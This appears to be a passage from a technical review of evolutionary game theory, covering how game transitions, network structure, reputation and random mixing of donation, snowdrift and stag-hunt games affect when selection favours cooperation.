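With k = 4, c = 1, b₁ = 2.8 and b₂ = 1.9, players who always cooperate have the advantage over players who never do. But selection favours small increases in p only if players already cooperate more than about 62 per cent of the time. Below that level, two partners rarely cooperate at the same step, so their link is usually in the poorer game.

### Equal neighbours and weak selection

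These thresholds apply to donation games on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also study networks where the number of neighbours varies, and find that changing games don't favour cooperation in snowdrift games the way they do in donation games. They use an exact method from *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), which replaces pair approximation with the average time that random walks from two players take to meet.

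The assumption of weak selection is harder to drop. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) gives an example on a 100 × 100 lattice with R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0. Under death-birth updating with a selection strength of 0.01, the population behaves much as it would without selection, and one type takes over. At a strength of 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist together, and their shares fluctuate around a steady level. The chance of a takeover is then a poor guide to how much cooperation the population will have. A version of pair approximation exists for strong selection, but Wang, Li and Szolnoki note that it gives no concise formulas and is not exact.

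## Does the network result hold for other dilemmas, irregular networks and groups?

Real networks usually have a few well-connected hubs and many players with only a few links. People also face snowdrift games and dilemmas that involve more than two players. Zhang and colleagues extended Su and colleagues' calculation to any network and any two-player game. They kept death-birth updating and a separate game on every link, but averaged each player's payoff over its neighbours, so a hub doesn't earn more just because it has more links.

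### Tracing ancestors on any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* traces lines of descent backwards in time. Under weak selection, a newcomer's parent is almost equally likely to be any neighbour of the player who died. The line traced back from any place on the network therefore moves from neighbour to neighbour as a random walk. The lines of two players eventually meet at a common ancestor. If that ancestor lived after the first mutant appeared, the two players must have the same strategy. Players whose lines take longer to meet therefore spend more time with different strategies.

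Let t₁ be the average meeting time for two neighbours, and let t₂ and t₃ be the times for players two and three random steps apart. A cooperator's rivals are two steps away, because the neighbours of a dead player compete for its place. The cooperator always pays the cost c, while a rival pays it only when it also cooperates, which gives the cooperator a disadvantage proportional to ct₂. But the cooperator's own neighbours cooperate more often than the rival's neighbours, who are three steps away from the cooperator. That advantage is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁). In a fixed donation game, selection therefore favours cooperation if

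b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

as long as t₃ is larger than t₁.

For 100 players with four neighbours each, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 49.5, 49 and 61, measured in the average time a line takes to move one step. The critical ratio is 49/(61 − 49.5), or 4.26, which agrees with the exact formula for regular networks. On a star, where all the other players are linked only to a central hub, every walk alternates between the hub and the outside. Three steps therefore end in the same kind of place as one step, so t₃ equals t₁. A cooperator helps its rivals as often as other cooperators help it, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

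The snowdrift game needs one more quantity. In a donation game, the effect of a player's action doesn't depend on what the partner does, so R − S − T + P is zero. In other games it usually isn't, and selection also depends on how often three players cooperate at the same time. Let m be the average time for three lines of descent to merge into one, starting from a player, a second player two random steps away, and a neighbour of the second. A single cooperator's chance of taking over then exceeds 1/N if

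(S − P)t₂ + (T − P)(t₃ − t₁) + (R − S − T + P)(m − t₁) > 0.

Zhang and colleagues based this condition on a general method from McAvoy and Allen's *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019). The meeting times solve a system of linear equations, one for each pair or trio of players. A network of 100 players has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios, few enough for a computer to handle. Without weak selection, the calculation would generally have to follow all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of cooperators and defectors. The condition reduces to the one-third rule on a large star and on a large complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else.

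Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D is easier, because the times for trios reduce to times for pairs. Zhang and colleagues found this by comparing two formulas for the same threshold, but it can also be shown directly. The relevant quantity for a trio is the total length of the family tree that joins the three players. Each branch of that tree lies on two of the three paths between players, so the total length is half the sum of the three path lengths.

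### Why the effective game is an approximation

To include changing games, Zhang and colleagues put the effective payoffs into the condition above and describe this as an approximate method. The condition is exact for a fixed payoff table under weak selection, but the effective payoffs assume that every link is already in the long-run game for its two players' current strategies. A new player actually starts with the games of the dead player it replaces, and its links take time to reach their long-run games. This delay hardly matters in a large population, but in a network of 24 players, one of the two players on a given link is replaced about once every 12 steps. The error could be larger still if the games change slowly.

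Zhang and colleagues checked the approximation on a scale-free network, which has a few hubs with very many links. They grew it by adding players who each linked to three existing players, preferring those who already had many links. Their simulations used δ = 0.01 and ten million runs for each setting, and the results closely matched the predicted thresholds.

### Donation games and snowdrift games respond differently

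In the main version of the model, two linked players play the richer game after they both cooperate and the poorer one after anything else. For the donation game on the scale-free network, the critical value of b₁/c was 9.92 when players always played the richer game. It fell to 6.84 when the game could change and the two benefits differed by the cost c. With c = 1, b₁ = 7 and b₂ = 6, selection therefore favours cooperation, although it would oppose cooperation in either game alone.

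In the snowdrift game, the same rule raised the critical ratio. On the scale-free network, the ratio was 1.15 in a fixed game and higher with a gap of 0.6c between the two games.

The contrast also appears on two networks for which Zhang and colleagues derived exact expressions from the effective game. A ceiling fan is a star whose outer players are also linked in pairs. Conjoined stars are two stars with linked hubs. The table gives critical values of b₁/c for very large versions of both, with a gap equal to the cost. It includes a two-player public goods game, in which a cooperator pays c to produce a benefit b that both players share equally. The public goods values come from Zhang and colleagues' formulas with no extra synergy between cooperators.

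| Network | Game | Always the richer game | Richer game only after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fan | Donation | 8 | 5.6 |
| Ceiling fan | Public goods | 1.78 | 2.02 |
| Ceiling fan | Snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 |
| Conjoined stars | Donation | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| Conjoined stars | Public goods | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Conjoined stars | Snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 |

The effective payoffs show where the difference comes from. In the snowdrift game they are as follows:

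| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | R = b₁ − c/2 | S = b₂ − c |
| Defector earns | T = b₂ | P = 0 |

A lone cooperator in a donation game gets nothing from its own act, so its payoff S is −c in both the richer and the poorer game. Moving a mixed pair to the poorer game therefore lowers only T, the defector's payoff. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator also uses the road it clears, so the poorer game lowers S and T by the same amount. This hurts cooperators more than defectors when cooperators are rare, because most of a cooperator's links are then to defectors, while most defectors have few or no links to cooperators.

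The one-third rule gives the size of the effect in a large complete network. The rule compares R + 2S with T + 2P, so S counts twice as much as T. Lowering T by the gap helps cooperators, and lowering S by the same amount hurts them twice as much. For the donation game, the rule gives b₁ − b₂ > 3c. For the snowdrift game, it gives

b₁/c > 5/4 + (b₁ − b₂)/(2c).

The snowdrift condition means that the average of b₁ and b₂ must exceed 1.25c. Switching between games therefore makes cooperation harder than always playing the richer game, but easier than always playing the poorer one, which would require b₂ alone to exceed 1.25c. The two networks in the table follow the same pattern. On the ceiling fan, the critical b₁ with switching is 1.52c, so b₂ is only 0.52c, less than half of what a fixed snowdrift game would need.

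At that value, b₂ is below c and the poorer game is a prisoner's dilemma. For both games to remain snowdrift games, b₂ must be larger than c. In a large complete network, a gap of more than c/2 then puts the average benefit above 1.25c, so selection favours cooperation despite the switching. Switching therefore harms cooperation only when the gap is small and both benefits are close to the cost, or when the poorer game is no longer a snowdrift game.

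### Cooperators compared with defectors

So far the test has been whether a single cooperator does better than a neutral mutant. When Zhang and colleagues compared ρ_C with ρ_D instead, the poorer snowdrift game made no difference. That comparison has the form σ(R − P) > T − S, where σ depends only on the network. In the effective snowdrift game, b₂ cancels out of the right-hand side, because T − S = b₂ − (b₂ − c) = c.

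The two tests differ because the comparison with defectors gives equal weight to the spread of a rare cooperator and the spread of a rare defector. A rare cooperator loses from the poorer game because most of its links are mixed. A rare defector loses for the same reason, and the two losses cancel. On a large network where everyone has four neighbours, cooperators do better than defectors if b₁/c exceeds 1.1, whatever b₂ is. The losses also cancel when mutation keeps both strategies present and the test is whether cooperators make up more than half the population on average.

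In the donation game, b₂ appears only in T, so it doesn't cancel. Its absolute size also matters in small populations. For a complete network of N players, the condition for ρ_C > 1/N is

(N − 2)(b₁ − b₂) > 3(N − 1)c + 3b₂.

With N = 100, c = 1 and a gap of 4, b₂ must be below about 32. Cooperators can't play against themselves, so they meet slightly fewer cooperators than defectors do, and this disadvantage grows with b₂. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as a critical value of b₁/c, but on a complete network b₁/c must be below this value, not above it, because t₃ − t₁ is negative.

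They found the same effect of b₂ under pairwise comparison. In a population of 100 individuals with four neighbours each, the gap needed for ρ_C to exceed ρ_D was close to Su and colleagues' 2c when b₂ was 2 or 3, but about 4c when b₂ was 100. The large-population rule therefore holds only if N is much larger than both k and b₂/c.

### Five observed networks

Zhang and colleagues also calculated thresholds for five networks based on observations of animals and people.

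| Network | Players | Links | Average number of neighbours | Largest number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming among Japanese macaques | 24 | 103 | 8.6 | 16 |
| Fungus beetles seen close together | 30 | 185 | 12.3 | 19 |
| Members of a karate club | 34 | 78 | 4.6 | 17 |
| Davis Southern women | 32 | 89 | 5.6 | 14 |
| Bottlenose dolphins often seen together | 62 | 159 | 5.1 | 12 |

Changing games made cooperation easier in the donation game and harder in the snowdrift game, as on the artificial networks. The games are hypothetical, since nobody measured what a macaque gains from being groomed or how that gain changes after a refusal. The Davis network is also a poor example of a social network among 32 women, because 14 of its "players" are events. The original data record which of 18 women attended which of 14 social events. These networks are small enough that the delay in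 updating games matters more than it does in a large population.

### Mixing the two dilemmas at random

On irregular networks too, random switching between richer and poorer versions of the same game never helps cooperation more than always playing the richest version. Randomly mixing different dilemmas can help more, because it can make cooperation possible where a donation game alone never would.

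Zhang and colleagues let every link be in the donation game with probability p and in the snowdrift game otherwise, with the same b and c in both. For a very large star, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > (5 + p)/[4(1 − p)].

An equal mixture needs a ratio of 2.75. With 90 per cent donation games the ratio rises to 14.75, and with donation games alone no ratio works. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the low payoff for mutual defection in the snowdrift game, which weakens a defector at the hub. The meeting times suggest a more direct reason. In the donation game on a star, b has no effect because it helps cooperators and their rivals equally. In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator also benefits from its own act, so b counts in its favour.

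The same formula applies to a very large complete network. In a smaller one with N players, cooperation becomes impossible if the share of donation games is above (2N − 4)/(2N − 1), which is 84 per cent for 10 players and 98.5 per cent for 100. Just below that limit, the required ratio is very large.

On a wheel, which is a star whose outer players also form a ring, the result depends on size. Wheels with up to eight players behave like complete networks. Larger wheels can support cooperation when players play only the donation game, above a ratio of about 7.7 if the wheel is very large. Adding snowdrift games lowers this threshold smoothly towards that of the snowdrift game.

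Pi and colleagues derived a rule for random mixtures of any games on large networks where everyone has k neighbours. If R = 1 and P = 0 in every game, cooperators do better than defectors when average greed plus average fear is below 2/(k − 1), which is 2/3 with four neighbours. In a prisoner's dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 0.5, the sum is 1, which is too high. Mixing it equally with a snowdrift game that has a greed of 0.5 and a fear of −0.5 lowers the average sum to 0.5, so cooperators do better. Pi and colleagues also looked for the mixture in which cooperators grow fastest. Because the growth rate is linear in the share of time spent on each game, no mixture beats the best single game, although which game is best can change as cooperators become more common.

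The order of the two dilemmas matters if the players' actions determine which one comes next. Suppose that mutual cooperation leads to the donation game and anything else leads to the snowdrift game. In a large complete network, cooperation then needs a ratio of only 1.5, because a lone cooperator gets the benefit of its own act. In the opposite order, R + 2S is smaller than T + 2P for every b, so no benefit is large enough. (Zhang and colleagues' formula for the opposite order gives a positive threshold on complete networks, but its denominator should contain t₃ − t₁, not t₃ − t₂.)

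### Changing costs and stronger selection

A game transition can change the cost of cooperating instead of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues set the cost at c₁ after mutual cooperation and at a higher value, c₂, after any other outcome. This made cooperation harder in both the donation game and the snowdrift game, again compared with always playing the better game. The higher cost falls only on the lone cooperator, so it lowers S and leaves the defector's payoff unchanged.

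On a very large ceiling fan, for instance, a donation game with b = 20 supports cooperation if the cost is below 2.5. If the cost is c₁ after mutual cooperation and c₁ + 1 otherwise, c₁ must be below about 1.93. A designer of such a game would therefore do better to cut the benefit after a defection than to raise the cost, since a smaller benefit penalises the defector while a higher cost penalises the exploited player.

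Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulations with strong selection, setting δ = 1 and making fitness grow exponentially with payoff. The effects were in the same direction as before in all three games. Some networks supported cooperation in the donation game only when the games changed, and others didn't support it even then. In the simulations that measured takeover time, changing games had no noticeable effect on it.

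Zhang and colleagues' result for public goods games seems to conflict with that of Hilbe and colleagues, who found that changing games greatly increased cooperation in groups of four. But Hilbe and colleagues' players remember the last round and can avoid the poorer game by continuing to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues' players always cooperate or always defect, so the threat of a poorer game can't change what they do.

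### Groups of three

When more than two players share a game, one defector may not be enough to move them to a poorer one. Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, studied random networks that combine ordinary links with groups of three. The members of each link or group play the richer game if at least two of them cooperate. In the poorer game, the payoff from meeting cooperators is lower by e.

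With b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, the links have the same effective game as in Su and colleagues' model, with a gap of e. The effective payoffs in a group of three are as follows:

| Other two members | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1.1 |
| One cooperates | 0.5 + a/4 | 0.5 − a/4 − e |
| Neither cooperates | −0.1 | 0 |

The number a sets how severe the dilemma is. If a is positive, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting whenever exactly one of the other two players cooperates, even if the game does not change.

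The group rule is weak in the first row. A defector with two cooperating partners still earns 1.1, because two cooperators are enough to keep the richer game. The rule is strong in the second row, where a player with one cooperating partner keeps the group in the richer game by cooperating and loses it by defecting.

In a large mixed population where groups make up a share h of all links and groups, the cooperators' payoff advantage is

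−h(a + 2c + 2e)x² + [e + h(a + 2c + e)]x − c.

Near full cooperation this is (1 − h)e − c, so full cooperation is stable only if (1 − h)e exceeds c. With e = 0.4, for example, a few defectors can always survive once groups make up more than 75 per cent of the total. The equation gives these outcomes for populations with only pairs or only groups:

| e | a | Only pairs | Only groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
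| 0.1 | 0.2 | Full defection | 79% cooperators from starts above 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Full cooperation from starts above 50% | 85% from starts above 15% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | Full cooperation from starts above 50% | Full defection |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | Full cooperation from starts above 25% | 79% from starts above 21% |

In groups, cooperation can often start from a smaller share of cooperators, but some defectors can persist. Cooperation can also disappear altogether if the dilemma is severe and the gap between the games is small. A larger gap, e, helped cooperation in every case that Chen and colleagues examined. However, these gaps are large, since an e of 0.4 is four times the cost of cooperating.

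Chen and colleagues compared the equation with simulations of 5,000 players, who each had 15 links and groups on average. The players used pairwise comparison, with rare mutations, and only the two players being compared updated their games. The simulations generally matched the equation. The main exception was at e = 0.8 with many groups, where the equation predicts that full defection is stable, but the simulated populations moved to cooperation from every starting point. Chen and colleagues attribute this to random copying and clusters of cooperators, neither of which is in the equation.

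### When cooperation makes defection more tempting

In most of the cases above, mutual cooperation leads to a richer version of the same game. Betz and colleagues studied links with the opposite kind of feedback, where cooperation tends to produce a game that favours defection. Their simulations used these payoffs:

| State of the link | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted (harmony game) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
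| Rich (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Two cooperators earn more on a depleted link than on a rich one, despite the names. At each update, a depleted link between two cooperators becomes rich with probability 0.8, and a rich one becomes depleted with probability 0.3. These probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5 for a cooperator and a defector, and 0.3 and 0.7 for two defectors. In the long run, a link is depleted 27 per cent of the time for two cooperators, 56 per cent for a mixed pair and 70 per cent for two defectors.

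If links change much faster than strategies, these shares give an effective game with R = 3.55, S = 0.56, T = 3.44 and P = 0.60. This is a weak stag hunt with a tipping point at 31 per cent cooperators, although neither of the two original games is a stag hunt. Negative feedback can therefore lead to full cooperation or full defection, depending on the initial share of cooperators.

Betz and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on a complete network, using pairwise comparison with strong selection (a strength of 5). Links were updated in 70 per cent of events and strategies in the rest. Populations that started with 20 per cent cooperators or fewer went to full defection, and those that started with 40 per cent or more went to full cooperation. Populations that started with 30 per cent could end in either outcome.

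Sparser networks of 10,000 players no longer had two outcomes. When everyone had ten neighbours, cooperation increased from every starting share tested, including 1 per cent. With four neighbours, the population moved towards an intermediate level of cooperation from every start, so cooperators survived when they started out rare but did not take over when they started out common.

The number of neighbours also affected the oscillations that appeared when links changed slowly. When 5 per cent of events updated links, the equations for a mixed population predict endless swings between nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. In the simulated complete network, one strategy disappeared after at most one swing. With ten neighbours the swings shrank over time, and with four neighbours the population settled at about 57 per cent cooperators. When 15 per cent of events updated links and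 selection was slightly weaker, the complete network kept oscillating without losing either strategy, while the sparser networks again settled.

Betz and colleagues derived a version of pair approximation that tracks the state of each link as well as the strategies at its ends and doesn't require weak selection. It predicted the loss of the two separate outcomes and the smaller swings on sparse networks, which the mixed-population equations did not predict. It was less accurate on square lattices, which have many short loops. It also predicted that the swings with ten neighbours would continue indefinitely, but they died out in the simulations.

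## What happens when individuals on a network drift among the three games?

In the model of Betz and colleagues, the partners' behaviour affects which game they play next. Feng and colleagues instead let each person on a network drift among the weak prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, regardless of anyone's behaviour. In a large mixed population, a small share of cooperators survived under the average of these games. On a network, clusters of cooperators and the speed of the drift could change that result.

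### How long people spend in each game

The games form a line, numbered from 0 to n. A person in game i moves up to the next game at rate λ_i and down to the previous one at rate μ_i. Mathematicians call this a birth-death chain, because it moves one step at a time, like a population that changes by single births and deaths. Balancing the moves between neighbouring games, as in the three-game example for a mixed population, gives the long-run share of time spent in game k as

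w_k = w_0 × (λ_0 λ_1 ⋯ λ_{k−1})/(μ_1 μ_2 ⋯ μ_k),

and w_0 follows because the shares must add up to 1.

Feng and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 1,000 individuals who all started in the prisoner's dilemma. With the rates from the mixed-population example, the number of individuals in each game settled after about 100 time units. This is consistent with the chain, in which any departure from the long-run shares eventually shrinks by a factor of e every 27 units. Over the last 9,000 of 10,000 steps, the average numbers were within 0.55 per cent of the formula in all six settings tested. The largest error was in the snowdrift game in one setting, where the simulation averaged 309.4 individuals and the formula gives 307.7.

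The close agreement is expected because each person changes games independently of their payoffs and of everyone else. The test confirms that the program runs the chain correctly, but it provides no evidence about cooperation.

### Cooperation on two networks

Feng and colleagues ran their main simulations on a square lattice of 40,000 players and a small-world network of 10,000, in which most links are local but some connect distant players at random. Half the players cooperated at the start, and everyone began in the prisoner's dilemma. Players updated by pairwise comparison with a selection strength of 10, so they nearly always copied a neighbour who earned clearly more.

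Most of the simulations also included reputation, and players chose which neighbour to consider copying with probability proportional to it. Reputations started at around 2, rose by 0.04 after each cooperative step and fell by 0.04 after each defection, within limits of 0.02 and 4. A cooperator at the upper limit was therefore 200 times as likely to be picked as a defector at the lower limit. A player with one such cooperator and three such defectors as neighbours would pick the cooperator 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if reputation didn't matter.

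Cooperation fell on both networks when players moved back towards the prisoner's dilemma faster. Feng and colleagues raised the rate at which players moved from the snowdrift game to the prisoner's dilemma, with b = 1.5, r = 0.5 and both forward rates at 0.03. On the lattice, cooperation fell from 100 to 57 per cent when players left the stag hunt at rate 0.02, and from 68 to 48 per cent when they left it at rate 0.04.

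Faster moves in the other direction increased cooperation. The next table shows the results of the stationary formula for three of these settings. In all three, the return rates are 0.03 from the snowdrift game to the prisoner's dilemma and 0.02 from the stag hunt to the snowdrift game.

| Both forward rates | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 83% | 14% | 3% | Many defectors on the lattice |
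| 0.035 | 24% | 28% | 49% | Above these rates, everyone cooperates on the small-world network |
| 0.045 | 17% | 26% | 57% | Above these rates, everyone cooperates on the lattice too |

A large mixed population would do much worse under the conditions in the last row. The averaged game there is a stag hunt with a tipping point at 68 per cent cooperators, so a population that started with half its members cooperating would end in full defection. The networks and the reputation rule together produced the opposite outcome.

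Feng and colleagues ran only one experiment without reputation. They fixed the rates so that players spent 57 per cent of their time in the prisoner's dilemma, 29 per cent in the snowdrift game and 14 per cent in the stag hunt, and varied the payoffs. With reputation, full cooperation appeared on the small-world network when b was below about 1.2 and r below 0.3, and full defection when b was above 1.9 and r above 0.8. The lattice was less favourable to cooperation, with full cooperation appearing only when b was below 1.05 and r below 0.05, and full defection when b was above 1.7 and r above 0.7. Removing reputation hardly changed the conditions for full cooperation but greatly enlarged the range of payoffs that led to full defection.

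They conclude that game transitions promote cooperation by themselves, though less than in combination with reputation. The experiment doesn't establish the first claim, because it had no control population that stayed in a single game. It also used only one set of transition rates, so the effect of changing them without reputation is unknown.

### Time share or switching speed?

When a single transition rate rises, players move more often, but they also spend a different share of their time in each game. For example, doubling the rate from the prisoner's dilemma to the snowdrift game reduces the share of time players spend in the prisoner's dilemma. Raising the rate from the snowdrift game to the stag hunt also reduces it, but indirectly, because a player in the stag hunt is two moves away from the prisoner's dilemma. The results for each transition rate are therefore what we would expect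 if only the shares of time mattered. Isolating the effect of speed would require changing all four rates by the same factor.

One of Feng and colleagues' experiments comes close to this. They fixed the switching rates so that players spent a quarter of their time in the prisoner's dilemma, a quarter in the snowdrift game and half in the stag hunt, then changed how often players updated their strategies. They used intervals of 0.5, 1 and 5 time units, so the speed of switching relative to updating varied tenfold. Cooperation took longer to level off with longer intervals, but this would happen anyway because players updated less often. Cooperation was higher when the intervals were random, following an exponential or power-law distribution. But players all updated at the same moment only when the intervals were fixed, so the difference may come from whether neighbours updated together. Reputation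 was also included throughout the experiment.

### What the averages predict

In Pi and colleagues' theory, only the share of time spent in each game matters. The game is assigned to the link between two partners, so both use the same payoff table. Each game lasts for a random time that can follow any distribution. If two games alternate, the share of time spent in the first is its mean duration divided by the sum of the two mean durations.

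Since the games change regardless of strategy, Pi and colleagues replace each payoff in the pair approximation with its average over the games. The rest of the derivation is the same as for a fixed game under death-birth updating and weak selection. For R = 1 and P = 0, a single cooperator's chance of taking over a large population exceeds 1/N if

3k > (2k² − 2k − 1)F + (k² − k + 1)G,

where F is average fear and G is average greed.

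The averaged payoff table for the three-game chain has R = 1, S = 1/30, T = 1.3 and P = 0. With four neighbours, selection favours cooperation when 25R + 23S > 13T + 35P. The left side is 25.8 and the right side is 16.9, so the condition holds. In a large mixed population, the same table fails the one-third rule.

The network deserves the credit for this result, because with four neighbours each of the three games passes the test alone. With eight neighbours, the mixture makes a difference:

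| Game (b = 1.5, r = 0.5) | Mixed population | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | No |
| Snowdrift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | No |
| Averaged game | No | Yes | Yes |

Each entry shows whether ρ_C exceeds 1/N. With eight neighbours, it does not if players always stay in the prisoner's dilemma or always stay in the stag hunt. When players move among the three games, spending just over a quarter of the time in the snowdrift game is enough to raise ρ_C above 1/N.

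The comparison between cooperators and defectors has an odd feature with these tables. It depends on greed plus fear, which equals 2r − 1 in both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. If w is the share of time in the prisoner's dilemma, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D when

w(b − 1) + (1 − w)(2r − 1) < 2/(k − 1).

Spending more time in the stag hunt and less in the snowdrift game therefore has no effect on this test. Feng and colleagues explain their results partly by ranking the stag hunt as friendlier to cooperation. Under weak selection, however, Pi and colleagues' formulas imply that this is true only when cooperators make up more than 50 per cent of the population. Below 50 per cent, the snowdrift game is friendlier. This holds for any r and any number of neighbours above two. Someone could favour cooperation by choosing the game according to the current share of cooperators, but the switching would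 then no longer be exogenous.

These conditions don't explain Feng and colleagues' simulations. Their players used pairwise comparison. Under that rule, a large regular network gives no advantage in the test of ρ_C against ρ_D when selection is weak, so the averaged table fails that test. Selection was also very strong in their simulations, and players preferred to copy others with good reputations.

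Pi and colleagues tested their conditions on lattices of 100 players, each with four or eight neighbours, and on a larger lattice of 500. They estimated each fixation probability from 500,000 runs. Cooperation lost its advantage at payoffs close to those predicted, whether game durations followed uniform distributions, exponential distributions or one of each. This supports the claim that mean durations are enough to predict the outcome.

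The comparisons of different durations, however, again changed the share of time spent in each game. In one test with uniform distributions, the milder game lasted 50 to 150 time units, and the harsher one lasted either 50 to 100 or 50 to 200. The shorter range gave cooperators a better chance, but it also raised the milder game's share of time from 44 to 57 per cent.

Pi and colleagues also report that variable games promote cooperation more than fixed ones. Their simulations compared an equal mixture of two games with a population that always played the first. The mixture produced more cooperation because the second game was milder at the payoffs tested, so always playing the second game would have produced even more.

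### Permanent and temporary differences

How long each player keeps the same game can matter under strong selection. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Different perceptions of social dilemmas*, compared the two extremes on a square lattice. Every player had the same temptation T, with R = 1 and P = 0, but half had S = Δ and played a snowdrift game, while the other half had S = −Δ and played a prisoner's dilemma. The average of the two games was the weak prisoner's dilemma. In one version, players kept the same payoffs for life. In the other, they drew one of the two sets of payoffs, with equal chances, each time they played.

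Players spent the same shares of time in each game in both versions, so this comparison isolates the effect of switching speed more clearly than any of the experiments on drifting games. In both versions, cooperators survived at higher temptations than in the weak prisoner's dilemma, but the improvement was smaller when players kept changing tables. In a large mixed population, cooperators died out in both versions.

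Permanent differences between players helped cooperation because some cooperators became lasting models for their neighbours. A cooperator with a positive S earns something even from defectors, so it can remain successful at the edge of a cluster. Wang and colleagues tracked who copied whom and found that players with S = −Δ copied players with S = Δ more often than the reverse. As a result, even players with a negative S cooperated more than players in an ordinary weak prisoner's dilemma. This advantage doesn't last when everyone draws a new payoff table at each play.

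The effect also appeared on a scale-free network when only the best-connected 2 per cent of players had the positive S. Everyone else had a slightly negative S, which kept the average at zero. With Δ = 0.8, cooperators and defectors coexisted over almost the whole range of temptations tested.

Feng and colleagues' players are between these extremes. At rates between 0.02 and 0.08, they typically stay in one game for ten or more rounds of strategy updates, long enough for a player in the snowdrift game to influence several neighbours. Slower drift might therefore increase cooperation on the lattice, but Wang and colleagues did not include the stag hunt or test intermediate speeds. The stag hunt could reverse the effect, as it did when Szolnoki and Perc made whole seasons longer.

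Even when players constantly draw new games, a network doesn't always behave as though everyone played the average of those games. *Cooperation in two-dimensional mixed-games* (Amaral, Wardil and da Silva, 2015) models a network in which each link draws one of two games at every step, and both partners play it. The paper shows that this network is equivalent to one where everyone plays the averaged game if players' strategies are statistically independent of the games on their links and the probability of copying another player's strategy is a linear function of payoffs.

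Neither condition holds exactly on a lattice with pairwise comparison, but when the games were similar, cooperation was still close to its level in the averaged game. In one simulation, a mixture of a snowdrift game and a stag hunt produced the same level of cooperation as their average, which was a prisoner's dilemma. When the games differed more, cooperation was higher than in the averaged game, but by no more than 0.1.

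The shape of the copying rule explains part of this increase. Suppose a defector compares itself with a cooperator who earns 1 less. With a selection strength of 1/0.3, it copies the cooperator with probability 3 per cent. If random games make the cooperator's payoff 1 higher or 1 lower with equal chance, the probability becomes either 50 or about 0.1 per cent, which averages 25 per cent. The average payoffs stay the same, but the defector's advantage in copying shrinks. Consistent with this, Amaral and colleagues found no systematic increase over most of the range with a rule in which the probability of copying rises in proportion to the payoff difference.

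Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, found larger effects on other networks. They mixed a snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma whose values of S were equally far above and below the average. When that distance was below 0.2, the mixture behaved like the averaged game on every network and under every updating rule they tried. At larger distances, the share of cooperators rose by up to 0.15 in one of their scale-free models and by almost 0.3 in some cases on random networks. On a lattice where everyone updated at once, a distance between 0.2 and 0.6 could restore cooperation at a temptation where it would disappear in the averaged game.

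In this model, too, cooperators were more likely to have played the snowdrift game. Some players got several snowdrift games in a row by chance, and they could start small clusters of cooperators that later survived in the prisoner's dilemma. Chance didn't help defectors in the same way, because two defectors earn the same in both games.

When r = 0.5, S is 0.5 in Feng and colleagues' snowdrift game and −0.5 in their stag hunt, each 0.5 from the average of the two. That is well outside the range where Amaral and colleagues found the averaged game reliable. The averaged table may therefore understate cooperation on Feng and colleagues' networks, even without the effect of reputation.

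### When behaviour influences the drift

Drift can also depend partly on what people do. *Evolutionary Cooperation with Game Transitions via Markov Decision Chain in Networked Population* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov decision chain, in which the probabilities of moving between games depend on whether a player cooperates or defects. The players move among three donation games with benefits of 3, 4 and 5 and a cost of 1, all of which are prisoner's dilemmas.

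At each step, a player moves towards the richest game, or stays there, with probability u + d after cooperating and u − d after defecting. Otherwise the player moves towards the poorest game or stays in it. If d = 0, behaviour has no influence and the drift is exogenous, as in Feng and colleagues' model. With u = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the long-run shares of time for players who keep the same strategy are as follows:

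| Player | Poorest game | Middle game | Richest game | Average benefit from a cooperating neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 21% | 32% | 47% | 4.26 |
| Defector | 47% | 32% | 21% | 3.74 |

A cooperator therefore gets 0.53 more than a defector from each cooperating neighbour. This lowers greed in the effective game from 1 to 0.47 but leaves fear at 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors would take over a large mixed population. If the benefits of neighbouring games differed by more than 1.9 instead of 1, greed would be negative and the game would be a stag hunt.

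Luo and colleagues simulated 3,000 players on a small-world network, with an average of six neighbours each. Cooperation rose with both u and d. The rise with d is evidence that feedback helps, since the simulations included d = 0 as a control. The rise with u again mainly reflects how much time players spend in each game. Without feedback, raising u from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the share of time in the richest game from 5 to 76 per cent. Switching speed can't vary separately in these simulations, because every player in the middle game leaves it at the next step.

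Luo and colleagues emphasise that cooperation spread even though the benefit-to-cost ratio in all three games was below six, the average number of neighbours. But the rule that this ratio must exceed the number of neighbours (b/c > k) applies to death-birth updating under weak selection. In their model, players compared themselves with their highest-earning neighbour and copied under strong selection, so the rule does not apply.

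Luo and colleagues calculate how many players are in each game by averaging the long-run shares for cooperators and defectors, weighted by how common each type is. The results matched the simulations to within 0.5 per cent, but they tested the method only with d = 0.02 and d = 0.04, where the two types drift almost alike. With larger differences, players who had recently changed strategy might not yet be spread among the games in their new long-run shares. Luo and colleagues also let players plan several moves ahead by playing simulated rounds with their neighbours, and cooperation fell noticeably once players planned two moves at a time instead of one.

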